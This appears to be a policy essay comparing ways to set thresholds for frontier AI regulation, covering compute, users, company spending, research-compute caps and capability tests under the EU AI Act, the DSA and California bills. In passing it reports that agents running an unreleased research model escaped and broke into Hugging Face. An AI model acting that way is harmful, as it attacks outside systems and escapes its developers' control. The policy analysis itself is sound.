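At the same hearing, Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, asked whether the threshold should be lowered, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Guru said one of Anthropic's own incidents had involved a model below the frontier. A year earlier, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it had accepted 10^26 as a starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

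In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and maintain strong security. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

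In October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates found it too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft fell well short of the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the opposite criticism, that the draft would cover too many companies. In a post of 17 October, he conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP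 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks's figure is right for the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, which used about 94 times as much compute as the proposed threshold. It describes the frontier less well, because Anthropic says some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is within a factor of ten of the threshold.

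Sacks's best argument is that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies, because it becomes easier to reach every year. A well-funded start-up can already afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. An audit that OpenAI would barely notice could use up a start-up's budget for its next model, so a safety law might leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

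Anthropic's best argument is that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2×10^26 in 2023. If a law is meant to cover models that can find serious software flaws or help make biological weapons, its threshold has to fall as those abilities require less compute. A 10^26 threshold would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the rule Anthropic is asking for would regulate many of its own products.

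Anthropic's response to concerns about start-ups is to exempt companies with low revenue or spending. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited such exemptions in August and wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors.

If lawmakers keep that test, the compute line matters less than either side suggests. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP with 1% or 2% of that budget, so nearly every company that passed the spending test would probably have a model above the line. The money tests would determine which companies the law covered, and the compute line would mainly exempt their smaller models. Sacks's objection would then apply to the dollar figures, which inflation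 and industry growth will also make easier to reach. Without a size test, his objection to 10^25 would be much stronger, because a start-up could face the full set of duties after a single training run.

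## Rules based on users, company size and research compute

Lawmakers who doubt that training compute is a good filter can instead base rules on how many people use a model, how large its developer is, how much of the developer's compute goes into improving AI, or what the model can do in tests. Each of these becomes known at a different time, which limits what a rule based on it can prevent.

| Basis of the rule | Example | When the figure is known |
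|---|---|---|
| Users | 45 million a month in the EU | After release |
| Company size | $1 billion a year on AI research | Before training, if planned spending counts |
| Research compute | A maximum share for AI research | While the research is under way |
| Capability tests | Breaking into a test network | Once there is a model to test |

### Users

The EU's AI Act uses reach as one reason to regulate models below its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market, unless shown otherwise, once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion and has no set threshold.

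The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes an overall assessment that considers a model's training data, its autonomy and the tools it can use as well as its number of users, so passing 10,000 business users does not automatically bring a model under the systemic-risk rules. In its guidance on agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. That is sensible, because a model with few users can still do a lot of damage if it can move money or change other companies' systems.

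The 10,000 threshold is low for a commercial model, given that Anthropic has about 40 million customers worldwide. Any popular model sold to businesses probably reaches it, even if the model is harmless. An open-weight model might never reach it, because companies can download the model without registering with the developer.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on online services, has a much higher threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT has passed it, and the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, users' mental and physical well-being, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent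 audits and give outside researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

Most of these harms grow with exposure, so the number of users is a reasonable trigger. If a service gave seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each month, it would affect 450 people in the EU at the DSA threshold. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, so the same rate would affect about 1,600.

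Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that those 159.1 million are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because a chat need not involve a web search. It is unsettled whether the designation covers the rest of the service. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) uses a local election as an example. The law should cover a request for a list of candidates, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. A narrow reading would leave a large gap, since people in distress mostly talk to the chatbot without searching the web.

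The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. But platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload, and Stan argues that the label would have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content.

Rules based on reach also take effect late. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Commission has treated it as an ordinary search engine since 2024. The stricter duties will start more than four years after its release. They can still prevent much of the harm from a service that people will use for years, but they would come too late for a model that could help someone build a weapon on the day it was released.

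A model can also be dangerous without having many users. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model, which no user threshold would have covered. The DSA also counts users separately for each service, so if fifty products with a million users each ran on one model, the model would reach up to 50 million people without any of the products reaching the threshold.

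### Company size

A developer's budget is known much earlier than its number of users. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they are training. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies covered by the rules would have duties relating to their research, security and internal use of AI as well as their products.

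Part of their case for using a company's yearly spending is that training compute has become hard to define. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, it is unclear whether all the compute that serves those customers counts as training. It is also unclear whether a rule should cover a new model trained below the threshold if a model above the threshold discovered its architecture. Each state could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Yearly spending is easier for legislators to follow and changes more slowly than training methods.

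Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weak but has been trained on hazardous biological data. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train.

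They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so American regulators largely supervise the bank itself. What a drugmaker does after a medicine leaves the factory doesn't usually make that medicine riskier, so regulators approve medicines one at a time. AI models served over the internet are more like the financial product, since their developers can change the model, its instructions or its safeguards at any time. Open-weight models fit the comparison less well, because the developer has little control over them after release.

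Rules based on company size suit dangers that come from how a leading developer works, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A rule covering OpenAI as a company could have required it to isolate its test agents properly and report any escape, regardless of the models' training compute.

The main objection is that small companies can build dangerous systems too. MiniMax and Z.ai, for instance, each spent less than $250 million on research compute in a year, and adding salaries probably wouldn't bring either to $1 billion. Matching a given model will also get cheaper over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, in three years a developer could spend $4 million to $9 million to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, even if chip prices didn't fall.

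A size test can still give early warning if the largest companies are the first to develop a dangerous ability. Regulators would learn about the ability from those companies and have some time before smaller developers caught up. Regulators would need another rule to control the smaller developers' models after that.

Specialised biology models are a harder case. The compute for a model like Evo 2 would cost about $2 million to $5 million at today's chip prices. The sample definition also covers only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a model that processes only DNA would probably be exempt however much its developer spent.

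Spending is a better measure than revenue for dangers that arise before a company has anything to sell. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt under a revenue test, but a $1 billion spending test would cover it once it spent the money on research. California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which frontier developers count as large. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

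### Research compute

Other proposals would limit how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. They are meant to slow development, especially if AI systems start doing most of the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement). Because the limits would apply during the research, they could take effect before a dangerous model exists.

A limit of this kind requires a way to tell what the chips are used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, describes one method. Under this method, the company keeps a database of every job its chips run, recording the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. Records of research jobs also link to their code and data. Records of inference show which model ran, how many tokens it handled and whether the output was later used in training.

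The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. An illustrative allocation for a company under no limit looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | Training stronger models, testing algorithms, producing data |
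| Serving customers | 19% | Chat apps, coding tools, other companies' software |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | Conversations later used to improve a model |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime, new equipment |
| Safeguards | 4% | Classifiers that check for misuse |
| Other research | 4% | Work with little effect on capabilities |

Capabilities work's share rises to 66% when it includes the customer use that feeds into training. In a second example, with a limit in place, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

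The company would publish its allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these reports first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

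They acknowledge that the line between capabilities research and other research is fuzzy. Their definition includes any research that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to present ordinary research as safety work, but a tight limit would also restrict some useful safety research. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably would probably count as capabilities research because it also makes them better products.

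An earlier proposal avoided this classification. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Anyone could then check whether it was really safety work, and competitors could copy any advance in capabilities, so a company would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety work.

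California may be the first to turn such ideas into law. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including staff, in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, wrote the most detailed analysis so far, *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

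From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute these developers could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a model's weights. The developer could test the model, train it further, sell access to it or use it for safety and security during this period, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

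Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, risk reduction and customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits, including a minimum share of compute for reducing risk. For each day of a violation, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue (also left blank), whichever was greater.

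Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could slow AI development by as much as a year, but their biggest concern is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. With a nine-month waiting period, the length they had suggested in August, a developer in April 2026 could have used models as old as Grok 4 for its research. But Alibaba's small Qwen 3.6 model, released that month and probably exempt, scored about as well as Grok 4. A company with a small model like that would lose little by waiting to use its larger ones.

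They also worry that the limits will come too late or be too loose. Independent verification of the compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the state would have no auditing power of its own. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, which would make the reported shares hard to compare. Start-ups would face no waiting period, so they could do AI research with a large developer's newest model before the developer was allowed to.

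Supporters of SB 27 disagree about its cap on the fraction of compute used for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement such a law badly or too aggressively. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, supports other parts of the bill but is uneasy about the cap.

A limit on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research does not limit the amount. OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a company growing that fast cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, its research compute would return to the original amount in about ten months. The cap would still have an effect, since without it the company would have more than three times as much research compute by then. But a regulator who wanted to hold research compute steady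 would have to keep lowering the percentage.

A fractional cap also favours companies with many customers. Under a 20% cap, a company needs at least four units of other computing for every unit of research. A company with a popular chatbot already has them, while a research laboratory without a product would have to find customers, do more safety work or leave chips idle, if idle chips count at all. The cap therefore pushes companies to use more of their compute to serve customers, and in Dean and Larsen's two examples that share more than doubles. This could slow the development of new dangers but increase exposure to those that existing models already pose.

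### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do measures risk more directly than counting chips, users or dollars. A rule could apply, for example, to any model that can break into a defended network without help. Most developers' safety frameworks already use such capability thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*. These thresholds would cover a small model with a dangerous skill but not a large harmless one, though they suit severe misuse better than accidents.

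The AI Act already has a test of this kind alongside its compute threshold. A model comes under the systemic-risk rules if technical evaluations show "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the definition is relative, the standard rises as the best models improve. A model with a skill that alarmed regulators two years ago could therefore no longer qualify on this ground, even though the skill is no less dangerous.

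Testing takes longer than counting FLOP because it requires a model to examine and a task that can still distinguish between models. Such tasks quickly become too easy. During 2026, models beat an easy test network from the UK AI Security Institute and then its hardest one, so a law that specified either network would soon have needed a new test. A biology test takes even more work if it has to measure how much a model helps people in a real laboratory.

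Getting two tests of the same model to agree is also hard. Suppose a law covers models that have at least a 50% chance of completing a certain attack, and a model succeeds in 3% of its attempts. With one attempt it is far below the threshold, but with 23 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is just over 50%. The law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the compute it may spend and whether its safeguards are on. Even then, a model that fails the test might still have the ability, and someone with more time or better tools might find it.

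Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. They add that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A compute or spending threshold, even a crude one, removes the incentive not to look if every developer above it must run the tests, whatever the results. This is a better argument for keeping such a threshold than its accuracy.

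California's AB 1, introduced on the same day as SB 27, combines the two. The bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and require large developers to assess severe risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. A user threshold, or a test required only before release, would miss models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents. State-assigned evaluators would provide independent oversight, and if the danger were serious enough, the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

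The most ambitious proposals would regulate the estimated risk itself. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a company to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so the choice of period matters. They consider such a rule the best in principle, because it would reward a developer for choosing a safer method even if it used ten times as much compute. But it would take longer to prepare, and the estimates would be subjective. The Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Regulators have far less data on failures of frontier AI and understand them far less well.
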